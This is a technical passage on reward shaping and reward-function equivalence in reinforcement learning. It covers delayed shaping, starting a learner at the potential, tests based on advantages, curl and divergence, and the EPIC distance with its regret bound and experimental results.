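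If the reward function's inputs cannot change, the designer can enlarge the states, as in the nine-state version of A, B and C, so that each new state contains the previous state p as well as the current state s. A reward on the new states can then pay for the step from p to s, but only one step late. To make up for the extra discount, the designer divides the shaping term by γ. On leaving (p,s), the agent receives the original reward plus

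[γΦ(s) − Φ(p)] / γ = Φ(s) − Φ(p)/γ.

The first shaping reward is zero because there is no previous state at the start. The two schedules compare as follows when the robot docks without a miss and the potentials are 2 in the hall, 6 in the doorway and 0 in the dock.

| Step | Ordinary shaping | One step late |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to doorway | 3.4 | 0 |
| Doorway to dock | −6 | 3.4 / 0.9 ≈ 3.78 |
| First step in the dock | 0 | −6 / 0.9 ≈ −6.67 |
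| Discounted total | 3.4 − 0.9 · 6 = −2 | 0.9 · 3.78 − 0.81 · 6.67 = −2 |

The last shaping term comes after the robot has docked. If the program ends the episode on arrival, that term is never added and the total is 3.4 instead of −2. The episode has to run for one more step, or the code has to add the missing term to the last reward.

With 100 states there can be 10,000 pairs of previous and current states. A state-action reward with four actions then needs 40,000 values, as many as a full transition reward. Most environments allow far fewer pairs. A 10-by-10 grid where the agent can only stay put or move to a neighbouring square has 460. The designer can also record only the previous potential instead of the previous state. If the potential takes ten values, 100 states become at most 1,000.

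From any state after the first, the delayed shaping rewards shift the return by −Φ(p)/γ, where p is the previous state. This shift is the same for every action, so the policy does not need to depend on p. However, the current state's value now varies with p, and if the learner does not receive p, this variation looks like noise.

The delay also weakens the guidance. With ordinary shaping, a good step can immediately bring a higher reward than a bad one. Here the agent has to take another step before it receives any shaping reward for its choice. An arrival-state reward avoids the delay because the agent receives it as soon as it enters the new state.

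Recording the previous state solves the problem only for some potentials. A designer might want a potential Ψ(p,s) on the new states, perhaps because approaching the doorway from the hall is better than approaching it from elsewhere. Its shaping term is γΨ(s,s') − Ψ(p,s), which again contains the next state. If an action can lead to several next states, a state-action reward can express this term only when Ψ(s,s') is the same for all of them. A potential that depends only on the previous state meets this condition, and the delayed shaping reward is the shaping term for such a potential, Ψ(p,s) = Φ(p)/γ. For other potentials, the designer would have to record a further state, and potentials on those longer states would raise the same problem.

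Bahrpeyma mentions a related method from 2003, *look-back advice*, which lets the potential depend on the action. The method combines the current state and action with the previous ones, so the program never needs the next action.

### Starting the learner at the potential

The designer can also leave the reward unchanged and adjust the learner's initial action values instead. Wiewiora proved that adding Φ(s) to these values produces the same updates as giving the learner shaping rewards. The learner still needs the next state, but it already uses that state to update its estimates.

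Let Q be the shaped learner's estimates and Q' = Q + Φ those of the other learner. After a step from s to s' with reward r, the second learner's error is

r + γ max Q'(s',a') − Q'(s,a) = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a).

The right-hand side is the shaped learner's error, so both learners change their estimates by the same amount, and the difference between the estimates remains Φ(s).

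For example, suppose the docking robot drives from the hall to the doorway and each update closes half of the error. The shaped learner's estimates start at 0. Its error is 3.4, so its estimate for the hall moves to 1.7. The other learner's estimates start at 2 for the hall and 6 for the doorway. Its error is 0.9 · 6 − 2 = 3.4, so its estimate for the hall moves to 3.7, still 2 higher than the shaped learner's.

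The two learners also behave alike if their choice of action depends only on the differences between action values in a state. Most common rules work this way, such as usually taking the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally choosing at random. Wiewiora extends the result from Q-learning to related methods and recommends this simpler approach for tasks with discrete states.

The equivalence holds only for a fixed potential because, as Müller and Kudenko point out, no choice of starting values reproduces a potential that changes during training. It also assumes that each state and action has its own entry in a table. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so an update for one state can erase the starting values of others. A designer can test for this by comparing the network's outputs before training and after the first updates, particularly in states the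 agent has not visited. Methods that learn a policy directly, without choosing actions by their estimated values, may have no action values to set.

Neither approach protects the agent from badly chosen values. Wiewiora cites earlier results on goal-finding tasks. If the starting values are below the optimal ones, the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic values in a deterministic environment, this time grows only polynomially.

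Shaping can fail even with an ideal potential. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal values as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly, while those that started at −1 or 1 had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. Wiewiora's result implies that unshaped agents would behave like these slower ones if their estimates started one unit above or below the optimal values.

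Starting values are also part of the learner, so a designer has to set them again for each new agent. The advantage is that the reward function specifies only the task.

### Storing averages or leaving shaping out

If the dynamics are known and fixed, a state-action reward can store the average of the shaping term for each state and action. In the example with state B, each action has one result, so the designer can store −0.2 for waiting and −2 for finishing. During training, the program can record γΦ(s') − Φ(s) at every step, average it for each state and action, and compare that average with the stored number. A growing gap means the dynamics have changed or the designer's model of them was wrong.

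The remaining option is to train without shaping. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each extra shaping component gives the agent something new to exploit. The LavaGap and FourRooms results also show that an unshaped agent can do better than one with a plausible bonus.

Extra training time is sometimes a good substitute for guidance. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Wang and colleagues trained without extra guidance for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000, which raised the average return from 453 to 882. A model-revised reward reached only 525 with the same total number of episodes. On DoorKey 8×8, however, training 50% longer raised success only from 2.3% to 4.7%. An agent that almost never reaches the goal has little to learn from, so a designer should check how often the agent reaches it before deciding to do without shaping.

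### Reasons to keep the reward narrow

A reward with fewer inputs is easier to audit. Someone could read through the few hundred values of a state-action reward, but would struggle to read the tens of thousands in a transition reward for the same task. Shaping also makes individual values harder to interpret. In the example with state B, the following rewards all express the same preferences.

| Potential of B | Reward for waiting | Reward for finishing |
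|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | −1 | 0 |
| −10 | 1 | 20 |

In every row, finishing at once is worth 10 more than waiting forever, even though finishing seems to be worth nothing in the second row and the agent seems to get a bonus for waiting in the third.

A state reward rules out this kind of hidden shaping here, because B is linked to the end, whose potential is zero. A state-action reward still allows it, because each action has only one result and all three rows fit. The same ambiguity affects rewards learned from data. Skalse and colleagues show that many different rewards can fit the data equally well.

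A designer can use shaping without making the task reward depend on the next state by putting the shaping in a separate function. An auditor can then read the task reward to see what the agent should achieve, and check the shaping function by recovering its potential from its values on self-transitions.

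## Testing whether two reward functions are equivalent

Two reward functions can contain different numbers and still express the same preferences, as the three rewards for waiting and finishing in state B did. You therefore can't check a rewritten reward function, or one learned from data, against the original by comparing entries. The right check depends on whether the two must be equivalent in every environment or only in one.

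### Agreement in every environment

Two rewards are *shaping-equivalent* if, for some positive number λ and some potential Φ,

R₂(s,a,s') = λR₁(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Two reward functions that differ only by positive scaling and potential-based shaping rank policies in the same order, whatever the dynamics. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for classes of rewards that differ by shaping alone.

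The converse needs a stronger condition than agreement about policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that two rewards are shaping-equivalent exactly when they rank all lotteries over trajectories in the same order from every starting state. A lottery is any probability distribution over trajectories, even one that no policy could produce.

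The proof compares each trajectory with a lottery between the best and the worst. Suppose that under R₁ the worst trajectory from a state returns 0, the best returns 10, and a third returns 7. The third then has the same expected return as a lottery with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst. If R₂ is equivalent to R₁, the same must hold under R₂. So if the worst returns −3 under R₂ and the best returns 17, the third must return 0.3 · (−3) + 0.7 · 17 = 11. All returns from that state under R₂ are therefore twice those under R₁, minus 3. Only scaling and shaping change returns in this way.

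The same result does not hold for rewards that merely rank all policies alike in every environment. Skalse and Abate (2022) give a counterexample in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. R₁ gives 1 when action a in state B leaves the agent in B and 0.5 when it takes the agent to C. R₂ swaps the two numbers, and both rewards give 0 for everything else. If a leaves the agent in B with probability p and otherwise takes it to C, its average reward is 0.5 + 0.5p under R₁ and 1 − 0.5p under R₂. Both averages are positive, so under either reward a policy is better the more often it takes a in B, after discounting. If a could also lead to other states, with a reward of 0, the averages would still be both positive or both zero.

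Yet the two rewards are not shaping-equivalent. If another action in B also leads to B or C and has zero reward, the shaping term must be zero on both moves, because it does not depend on the action. Matching the rewards for a would then require λ to be 0.5 on one move and 2 on the other. A lottery over trajectories could assign any probability to staying in B or moving to C, but in any given environment the policy can't change p.

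This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, which concerns whether an added term is safe for every original reward. Adding R₂ − R₁ preserves the optimal policies for this particular R₁, but not for some other rewards. If a designer later adds the same task reward to both R₁ and R₂, the resulting rewards can have different optimal policies. Shaping-equivalence is therefore the safer requirement for rewards that will be added to others.

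### Agreement in one environment

In a single known environment, many more pairs of rewards agree. *STARC*, by Skalse and colleagues, starts from a theorem in Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper that two rewards have the same policy ordering exactly when they differ by positive scaling, shaping and S'-redistribution. The theorem assumes that the agent can reach every state. Under that assumption, two rewards that agree for one distribution over starting states agree for every such distribution.

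A convenient test uses *advantages*. The advantage of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), the amount by which taking it once beats following the policy from the start. If r(s,a) is the reward averaged over next states, then

r(s,a) + γE[V(S')] − V(s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The left-hand side is the averaged reward, shaped with the policy's values as the potential. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this transformation to turn any reward into the advantages of a chosen policy. Shaping and S'-redistribution leave the advantages unchanged, and scaling multiplies them by λ. To compare two rewards, one can therefore pick any policy, compute its advantages under both, and check whether one set is a positive multiple of the other.

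Under the policy "always drive", only the docking robot's advantages for waiting in the hall and waiting in the doorway matter.

| Reward | Waiting in the hall | Waiting in the doorway | Same policy ordering here? | Shaping-equivalent to the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 11 for docking | −0.9 | −1 | – | – |
| Shaped with potentials 2, 6 and 0 | −0.9 | −1 | Yes | Yes |
| 22 for docking | −1.8 | −2 | Yes | Yes |
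| 5.5 for each attempt to dock | −0.9 | −1 | Yes | No |
| Original, minus 5 for waiting in the hall | −5.9 | −1 | No | No |

The reward for attempts agrees with the original because half of all attempts succeed. If the dock's entrance jammed, a robot that received 5.5 per attempt would drive at it forever and collect 55, while the original reward would give every policy 0.

The last reward in the table still makes "always drive" the only optimal policy. Skalse and Abate treat sharing optimal policies as a separate, looser relation. It allows any new state values, provided the rewards are set so that optimal actions achieve those values exactly and all other actions fall short by any amount. For the robot, the two advantages only have to stay negative. To preserve the whole policy ordering, they must also keep their ratio of 0.9 to 1. The looser relation is enough if the agent will be trained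 to the optimum, but real learners often stop at a good but suboptimal policy, and then the ranking of the other policies matters.

Two reward functions can agree in one environment and disagree completely in another. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper describes a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. An agent that tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose R₁ gives 1 for each of these three moves, while R₂ gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1 for an attempt to go right. If both also give the opposite rewards for moves to the left and nothing for straight moves up or down, they agree about every policy on the slippery grid. On a grid that isn't slippery, the agent only moves straight, so R₁ rewards it for going right but R₂ rewards it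 for going left.

### Comparing two narrow rewards

If R₁ and R₂ both depend only on the state and action, so does R₂ − λR₁. For the rewards to be shaping-equivalent, this difference must be a shaping term, and only a constant potential gives a shaping term that ignores the next state. Two state-action rewards are therefore shaping-equivalent only if

R₂(s,a) = λR₁(s,a) + c.

The same holds for two reward functions that depend only on the state. When γ = 1, the constant c must be zero. In a task that ends, c must still apply after the end.

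The test doesn't require searching for a potential. Suppose R₁ has the entries 0, 1 and 4, and the corresponding entries of R₂ are 3, 5 and 11. Solving R₂ = λR₁ + c for the first two entries gives λ = 2 and c = 3, and the third entry fits because 2 · 4 + 3 = 11. If the third entry of R₂ were 12 instead, no potential could account for the mismatch.

The test also gives the same result for every discount factor below 1, because a constant is a shaping term for all of them. This isn't true of transition rewards. In an example from Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper, an agent can go from a start state to the end directly or through a middle state. Giving the middle state a potential of 100 with γ = 0.9 adds 90 to the reward for the step into it and subtracts 100 from the reward for the step out. With a discount factor of 0.9 the changes cancel, but with 0.95 they lower the detour's return by 0.95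 × 100 − 90 = 5. If the detour was originally better by less than 5, the direct route is now better. Testing transition rewards for equivalence therefore requires knowing which discount factor the agent will use.

Restricting a reward function to fewer arguments leaves far more room for shaping when the environment is fixed. For example, averaging the shaped docking reward over next states gives the state-action reward in the right-hand column.

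| | 5.5 for each attempt | Shaped reward, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the hall | 0 | −0.2 |
| Drive from the hall | 0 | 3.4 |
| Wait in the doorway | 0 | −0.6 |
| Drive from the doorway | 5.5 | 2.2 |

No choice of λ and c turns one column into the other, but both give the same ranking of policies as long as attempts succeed half the time. Skalse and Abate (2022) explain why such pairs are easy to miss. When rewards depend only on the state and action, S'-redistribution alone changes nothing and shaping alone can only add a constant. Applied in sequence, they can add the shaping term for any potential, averaged over next states, because the intermediate reward can depend on the next state.

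### What a narrow signature reveals about a reward

An appendix to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* by Skalse and colleagues considers what follows for someone who infers a reward from behaviour. Restricting the inputs can only shrink the set of rewards that fit the data. For example, if the reward depends only on s and a, the action values determine it exactly:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(S')].

For driving from the doorway, this gives 10 − 0.9 · 0.5 · 10 = 5.5. An observer who allows transition rewards learns only that the average reward is 5.5, which fits both a reward of 11 for docking and a reward of 5.5 for each attempt. If the reward depends only on the current state, the state values of one known policy are enough to recover it, because R(s) = V(s) − γE[V(S')]. But if the observer assumes this and the true reward depends on the next state, the observer recovers an average and mistakes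 it for the reward itself.

The appendix also considers *Boltzmann policies*, which choose an action with a probability that grows exponentially with its advantage. When next states are random, such a policy can leave ambiguity about a narrow reward that noisy comparisons between whole trajectories would resolve. For example, storing the averaged shaping term changes no advantage, so the policy stays the same. But as the three-state example showed, it can shift the returns of two trajectories by different amounts, which comparisons between them would reveal. The appendix incorrectly states that the policy and the comparisons leave the same ambiguity for narrow rewards, because it treats shaping and S'-redistribution separately.

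The last case in the appendix is a reward that is itself random. If docking gave a reward of 22 half the time and 0 otherwise, every policy would have the same expected return as if docking always gave 11. An equivalence test for random rewards should therefore compare their means, unless the agent's objective depends on risk.

### Looking for a narrower equivalent

A designer may have a transition reward and want to know whether some state-action reward is shaping-equivalent to it. This is so exactly when the reward has the form q(s,a) + v(s'), or in other words when the difference

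R(s,a,x) − R(s,a,y)

between any two next states x and y is the same for every state and action. The following reward passes, with γ = 0.9.

| State and action | To A | To B | To C | Equivalent state-action reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a | 1 | 5.5 | 10 | 1 |
| A, b | 3 | 7.5 | 12 | 3 |
| B, a | 0 | 4.5 | 9 | 5 |
| B, b | 2 | 6.5 | 11 | 7 |
| C, a | −4 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| C, b | −4 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 |

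In every row, the entry for B is 4.5 higher than the entry for A, and the entry for C is 9 higher. The procedure has three steps:

1. Take v(s') from any row by subtracting its first entry, which gives 0, 4.5 and 9.
2. Check that every other row has the same differences.
3. Shape the reward with Φ = −v/γ, which is 0, −5 and −10 here. The dependence on s' disappears and the last column remains.

For example, the reward for taking a in A and arriving in B becomes 5.5 + 0.9 · (−5) − 0 = 1, and the reward for arriving in C becomes 10 + 0.9 · (−10) − 0 = 1. If the original reward for arriving in C had been 11 instead of 10, the two results would differ and no state-action reward would be equivalent to the original. Most transition rewards have no equivalent state-action reward.

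For a reward to be equivalent to a state reward, it must also not depend on the action, so it must have the form u(s) + v(s'). The reward in the table fails this second test because actions a and b have different rewards in state A. Shaping cannot remove this difference because the shaping term does not depend on the action.

The result can depend on which transitions the test includes. Suppose the docking code pays 11 whenever the next state is the dock and the current state is not. The reward for arriving in the dock instead of the hall is then 11 higher from the hall and the doorway, but not from the dock itself, so the test fails. This failure matters if the robot might be able to leave the dock, because it could then go out and come back for another 11, and a state reward cannot express that preference in every environment. If the designer knows that the robot can never leave, the test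 can omit the comparison from the dock, and the reward is equivalent to paying about 1.22 for each step in the dock. When the designer knows that some transitions are impossible, the test amounts to solving a set of linear equations for q and v such that q(s,a) + v(s') matches the reward on every possible transition.

### Collecting on leaving or on entering

A state reward always has an arrival-state reward as an equivalent. Use the reward itself as the potential, Φ = R. Then

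R(s) + γR(s') − R(s) = γR(s').

Giving the agent a reward of R(s) when it leaves state s is equivalent, under potential-based shaping, to giving it γR(s') when it enters the next state s'. Dividing the second reward by γ gives R(s') and doesn't change how policies are ranked. The R(s) and R(s') conventions therefore rank policies the same way when a task never ends.

Tasks that end are an exception, because the potential must be zero in terminal states. If the episode stops when the agent reaches a goal with a reward of 10, the agent receives that reward only when rewards are given for entering a state rather than for leaving it.

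The factor γ matters when the state reward is only one part of the total reward. Suppose a designer combines a reward for being in good states with a penalty for each action. Changing the state reward from R(s) to R(s') is equivalent, up to shaping, to dividing it by γ. With γ = 0.9, this increases its weight relative to the action penalty by about 11%, which can change the best policy.

### Curl: comparing two routes

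When neither reward is narrow, the potential is unknown and so is λ. Jenner and colleagues supply tests by treating shaping as a kind of calculus. They draw the states as points and the possible transitions as arrows, with separate arrows for different actions. On such a graph, the usual gradient of a height function is the difference in height between the two ends of an arrow. They add the discount factor and define

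(grad Φ)(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

which is the shaping term. In this calculus, the return of a trajectory plays the part of an integral along a path, and the telescoping sum says that the integral of a gradient depends only on the path's ends and length.

In ordinary calculus, the *curl* of a field shows whether the field could be a gradient. Here, Jenner and colleagues use the term *diamond* for a pair of two-step paths with the same start and the same end. The curl is the discounted reward along one path minus the discounted reward along the other.

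The docking robot provides a small example. It can wait in the doorway and then dock, or dock at once and stay in the dock. Under the original reward, the curl is

(0 + 0.9 · 11) − (11 + 0.9 · 0) = −1.1.

Under the shaped reward, waiting pays −0.6 and docking pays 5, so the curl is

(−0.6 + 0.9 · 5) − (5 + 0.9 · 0) = −1.1.

In both cases, docking one step later reduces the return by 1.1. Shaping has zero curl on every diamond, so adding it can't change this number. Scaling a reward by λ multiplies all its curls by λ. If R₁ and R₂ are shaping-equivalent, the curls of R₂ are therefore λ times those of R₁ on every diamond, so we can also find the scale by comparing curls.

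Suppose R₁ pays 2 for each step that starts in B and nothing else, and someone proposes this reward as an equivalent R₂:

| R₂ | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 0 | 4.5 | 9 |
| From B | −1 | 3.5 | 8 |
| From C | −10 | −5.5 | −1 |

A third reward, R₃, gives 7 for each step from B and 10 for each step from C. This is the earlier reward with the plain state bonus, which made an agent leave B when it should have stayed. The curls on three diamonds are as follows.

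| Pair of paths | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B–C and A–A–C | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| B–B–A and B–A–A | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| A–C–A and A–A–A | 0 | 0 | 9 |

R₃ fails on the last line, because multiplying 0 by any λ cannot give 9. The curls of R₂ suggest that λ = 2. To finish the test, one can subtract 2R₁ from R₂ and recover the potential from the self-transitions, as when checking shaping code. The self-transition differences are 0, −0.5 and −1, which give potentials of 0, 5 and 10. These potentials reproduce the other six differences.

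Zero curl on every diamond proves that a reward is a shaping term only if the graph has enough diamonds, meaning that any two transitions from the same state can continue to a common state on the next step. Jenner and colleagues prove this by filling the space between two infinite trajectories with diamonds. The difference between the trajectories' returns is then the discounted sum of the diamonds' curls, plus a remainder that discounting shrinks to zero.

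The zero-curl condition fails when paths never meet again. Suppose an agent chooses one of two rooms and stays there forever, receiving a reward of 1 per step in one room and 0 in the other. No two different paths have a common end, so every curl is zero, even though the first room is clearly better.

A different test works on any graph in which every state has at least one outgoing transition. Let D = R₂ − λR₁ for a candidate λ. For each state s, follow any one infinite trajectory, add up the discounted values of D, and set Φ(s) to minus the total. If D is a shaping term, Φ must be its potential, so the last step is to check that D = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on every transition from s to s′. In the two rooms, with D equal to 1 per step in the paying room and γ = 0.9, the potentials are −10 in the paying room and 0 in the other. The starting state would need a potential of −9 to fit the transition into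 the paying room and 0 to fit the transition into the other, so D is not a shaping term.

### When only some transitions are possible

A designer who knows which transitions are possible should run these tests only on those transitions. Even then, two reward functions that fail may still rank all policies the same way if the agent can't control some outcome. Suppose a state has only one action, which leads to x or y, and a new reward function adds 1 for reaching x. Every policy must take that action, so the extra reward doesn't change how policies rank from that state, even though it isn't a shaping term.

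Jenner and colleagues extend the 1999 theorem under a condition that excludes such cases. The condition, which they call *distinguishing actions*, requires that for any two possible successors of a state, the agent can choose between them in at least one environment consistent with the known transitions.

They also show that if an added term preserves the optimal policies for every original reward, it preserves the whole policy ordering too. Such a term must preserve the optimal policies even when the original reward is zero everywhere. All policies are optimal under the zero reward, so the term alone must give them all the same return. Adding it to any other reward therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. The difference between preserving the optimal policies and preserving the ordering matters only when comparing two particular rewards,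 such as the robot's original reward and the one with a penalty in the hall.

### One representative for each class

One can test whether two rewards are equivalent by converting each to a standard member of its class, the set of rewards that differ from it only by shaping, and comparing the results. This avoids searching for a potential that connects them. Jenner and colleagues choose the member with zero *divergence* in every state. The divergence at a state s is the total reward on arrows out of s, minus γ times the total on arrows into s. Both totals can multiply each arrow's reward by a positive weight, and the result can be divided by a weight for the state, which doesn't affect whether it is zero. Each class contains exactly one member with zero divergence in every state, and that member also has the smallest weighted sum of squares.

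Finding the potential means solving one linear equation per state. In an example with two states, X and Y, the four possible moves have equal weight and γ = 0.9. The agent can receive a state reward of 1 in Y either on leaving Y, as R(s), or on entering it, as γR(s').

| | X to X | X to Y | Y to X | Y to Y | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(s) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| γR(s') | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.62 |
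| Zero-divergence member of both classes | −0.472 | 0.025 | −0.025 | 0.472 | 0.45 |

Both conventions lead to the same representative, which confirms that they are equivalent. At X, the rewards on the outgoing arrows sum to −0.447, which is 0.9 times the sum of the rewards on the incoming arrows (−0.497).

The representative gives different rewards for the transitions X to X and X to Y, so it depends on the next state even though its equivalence class contains a state-only reward. Code that stores only state-action rewards could not store it. To allow for scaling as well, one checks whether one representative is a positive multiple of the other. The weights must be the same for both rewards, because different weights produce different representatives.

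Learned rewards contain small errors, so an exact match is unlikely. But the conversion doesn't magnify these errors. Jenner and colleagues prove that two representatives are never further apart, measured by the weighted sum of squares, than the original rewards.

When there are too many states to list, one can approximate the potential with a neural network, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) does. It trains the network to find an equivalent reward function that people can read more easily. This requires a differentiable measure of readability, but the reward function can be any code. The same method can test whether R₁ and R₂ are equivalent if the network Φ is trained to minimise the squared difference between R₂ and λR₁ + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), with λ kept positive and adjusted at the same time. A difference close to zero on transitions not used in training is good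 evidence that the rewards are equivalent on transitions of that kind. A large difference is harder to interpret, because training may have failed to find the right potential.

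## Measuring the distance between reward functions

A reward learned from data almost never matches the true one exactly, so it fails a strict equivalence test even when it is good enough to use. People usually judge such a reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. Gleave and colleagues point out that the agent may do badly because of the training algorithm rather than the reward, and may do well even when the reward is wrong. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, and the error shows only when A is out of reach and the agent goes to C instead of B.

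*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proposes comparing two reward functions directly with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC is a *pseudometric*, a distance that can be zero between two different objects, so it can assign zero distance to reward functions that differ only by potential-based shaping.

### How EPIC works

EPIC first converts each reward to a canonical form:

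C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')].

Here S and S' are states drawn independently from a distribution that the user chooses, and A is an action drawn from another. The formula is easier to read if m(s) stands for the average reward of a step from s, with a random action and a random next state, and M stands for the average of m over all states. Then

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM.

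The canonical form is therefore the original reward, shaped with m as the potential, plus a constant. Like the zero-divergence form of Jenner and colleagues, it gives one representative for each class of rewards that differ by shaping, but computing it requires only averages, not solving a system of linear equations.

Shaping R with a potential Φ whose average is c adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward and changes m(s) by γc − Φ(s). The term γm(s') therefore changes by γ²c − γΦ(s'), which cancels the added γΦ(s'), and −m(s) changes by Φ(s) − γc, which cancels the added −Φ(s). The change in −γM cancels the remaining constant, γ²c − γc.

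Next, the user draws transitions from a *coverage distribution*, the distribution over transitions on which the two rewards are compared, and computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The EPIC distance is the *Pearson distance* between them,

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance between two reward functions is 0 when their canonical rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are perfectly negatively correlated. Correlation ignores positive scaling and added constants, so the user can leave out the last term of the canonical form, which is constant.

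### What EPIC does to narrower rewards

For a state reward, m(s) equals R(s), so the two R(s) terms cancel. The canonical form is then γ[R(s') − M], which depends only on the state the agent enters.

| Original reward | Canonical form |
|---|---|
| R(s) | γ[R(s') − M] |
| R(s') | R(s') − M |
| R(s,a) | R(s,a) − m(s) + γ[m(s') − M] |
| R(s,s') | another reward of the form R(s,s') |

The canonical forms of state rewards and state-action rewards depend on the next state, so a program that can store only those two types of reward can't store their canonical forms. The comparison code has to accept the next state even if neither reward uses it. For two state rewards, EPIC reduces to the Pearson distance between their values in the next state.

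Adding potential-based shaping to a reward of the form R(s,s') gives another reward of the same form. Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022), in *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, use EPIC to compare rewards of this form. Each skill that a robot has already practised has its own reward, and their program picks the skill whose reward is closest to that of the new task. In a simulated pushing task, the chosen skill scored 80.2 before any further training, compared with 72.1 to 75.4 for methods that tried skills out in the environment. In a reaching task, trying out a grid of skills scored slightly higher than using EPIC, at 97.3 against 95.9.

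A two-state example shows the problem with removing a reward's dependence on the next state before comparing it with another reward. The states are A and B, the discount factor is 0.9, and all distributions are uniform. R₁ gives 1 for each step that starts in B and 0 for each that starts in A. R₂ is R₁ shaped with the potential Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2. A third reward averages R₂ over next states, so it depends only on the current state.

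| | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R₂ | 0 | 1.8 | −1 | 0.8 |
| R₂ averaged into a state reward | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Canonical form of R₁ | −0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| Canonical form of R₂ | −0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| Canonical form of the averaged reward | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |

R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, but their correlation is about −0.49, which gives a plain Pearson distance of about 0.86. Their EPIC distance is 0 because their canonical forms are identical. Averaging R₂ makes its canonical form the exact opposite of R₁'s, which raises the EPIC distance to 1, the maximum.

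EPIC's result for the averaged reward is correct, because an agent that can choose where to go would stay in B under R₁ but in A under the averaged reward. If Φ(B) = x, the averaged reward for B exceeds that for A by 1 − x. The distance to R₁ is therefore 0 when x < 1 and 1 when x > 1. When x = 1, the averaged reward is constant, so the correlation is undefined. With more than two states, the distance can also be between 0 and 1.

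### What a small distance guarantees

The return that an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward is its *regret*. Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent with the best policy for R_B instead of the best policy for R_A has a regret under R_A of at most

16K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the reward and D is the EPIC distance. The number K expresses the coverage condition. For every transition, K times its probability in the coverage distribution must be at least the probability with which either optimal policy makes that transition at any given time. If one of these policies makes a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no guarantee.

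A uniform coverage distribution always meets the condition, with K at most |S|²|A|, but the bound can then be very loose. Suppose the agent in the two-state example has one action that leads to A and one that leads to B. Then K is 8 and the root mean square of R₁ is about 0.71, so the bound is about 905 times the distance. No policy can lose more than 9 in this environment, so the bound is useful only when the distance is below about 0.01.

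The distance between two reward functions gives no matching lower bound on regret. Gleave and colleagues note that if an environment moves the agent to a random state regardless of its action, every policy has the same return, so even opposite rewards lead to no regret.

### Why coverage matters in practice

Since the bound is loose, the case for EPIC rests largely on experiments. In PointMaze, a simulated point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues measured the distance from the true reward to several others, using transitions from random actions, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They then trained agents on each reward in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

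| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| R(s) learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
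| R(s,a) learned from demonstrations | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance went with a good return in both mazes, and the choice of transitions made little difference. The last reward, Mirage, was built to fool the method. It equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where it is higher than at the goal. Random actions rarely lead there and the expert almost never passes it, so both sets of transitions give a tiny distance, even though an agent trained on Mirage does very badly. Only the mixture's transitions reveal the problem, because the mixture often gets past the wall and then wanders.

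Two simpler methods did worse than EPIC. One correlates the total rewards of whole episodes. Shaping shifts these totals by the potential of the starting state, so the method fails when episodes start in different states. On a task with random starts, it gave two equivalent rewards a distance of 0.56. The other method searches for the closest pair of equivalent rewards. It gave the same two rewards a distance of 0.58 because the search was inexact, and one set of comparisons took 31 hours. EPIC took under two hours, or 17 seconds at lower precision.

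More recent evidence is less favourable. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines methods that revise a reward over several rounds. The distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward had almost no relation to how well agents scored. The rank correlation was −0.08 on a set of robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on a set of simulated-physics tasks, although it reached ±0.4 on individual tasks. Revising the rewards also did not bring them closer to the benchmark's reward.

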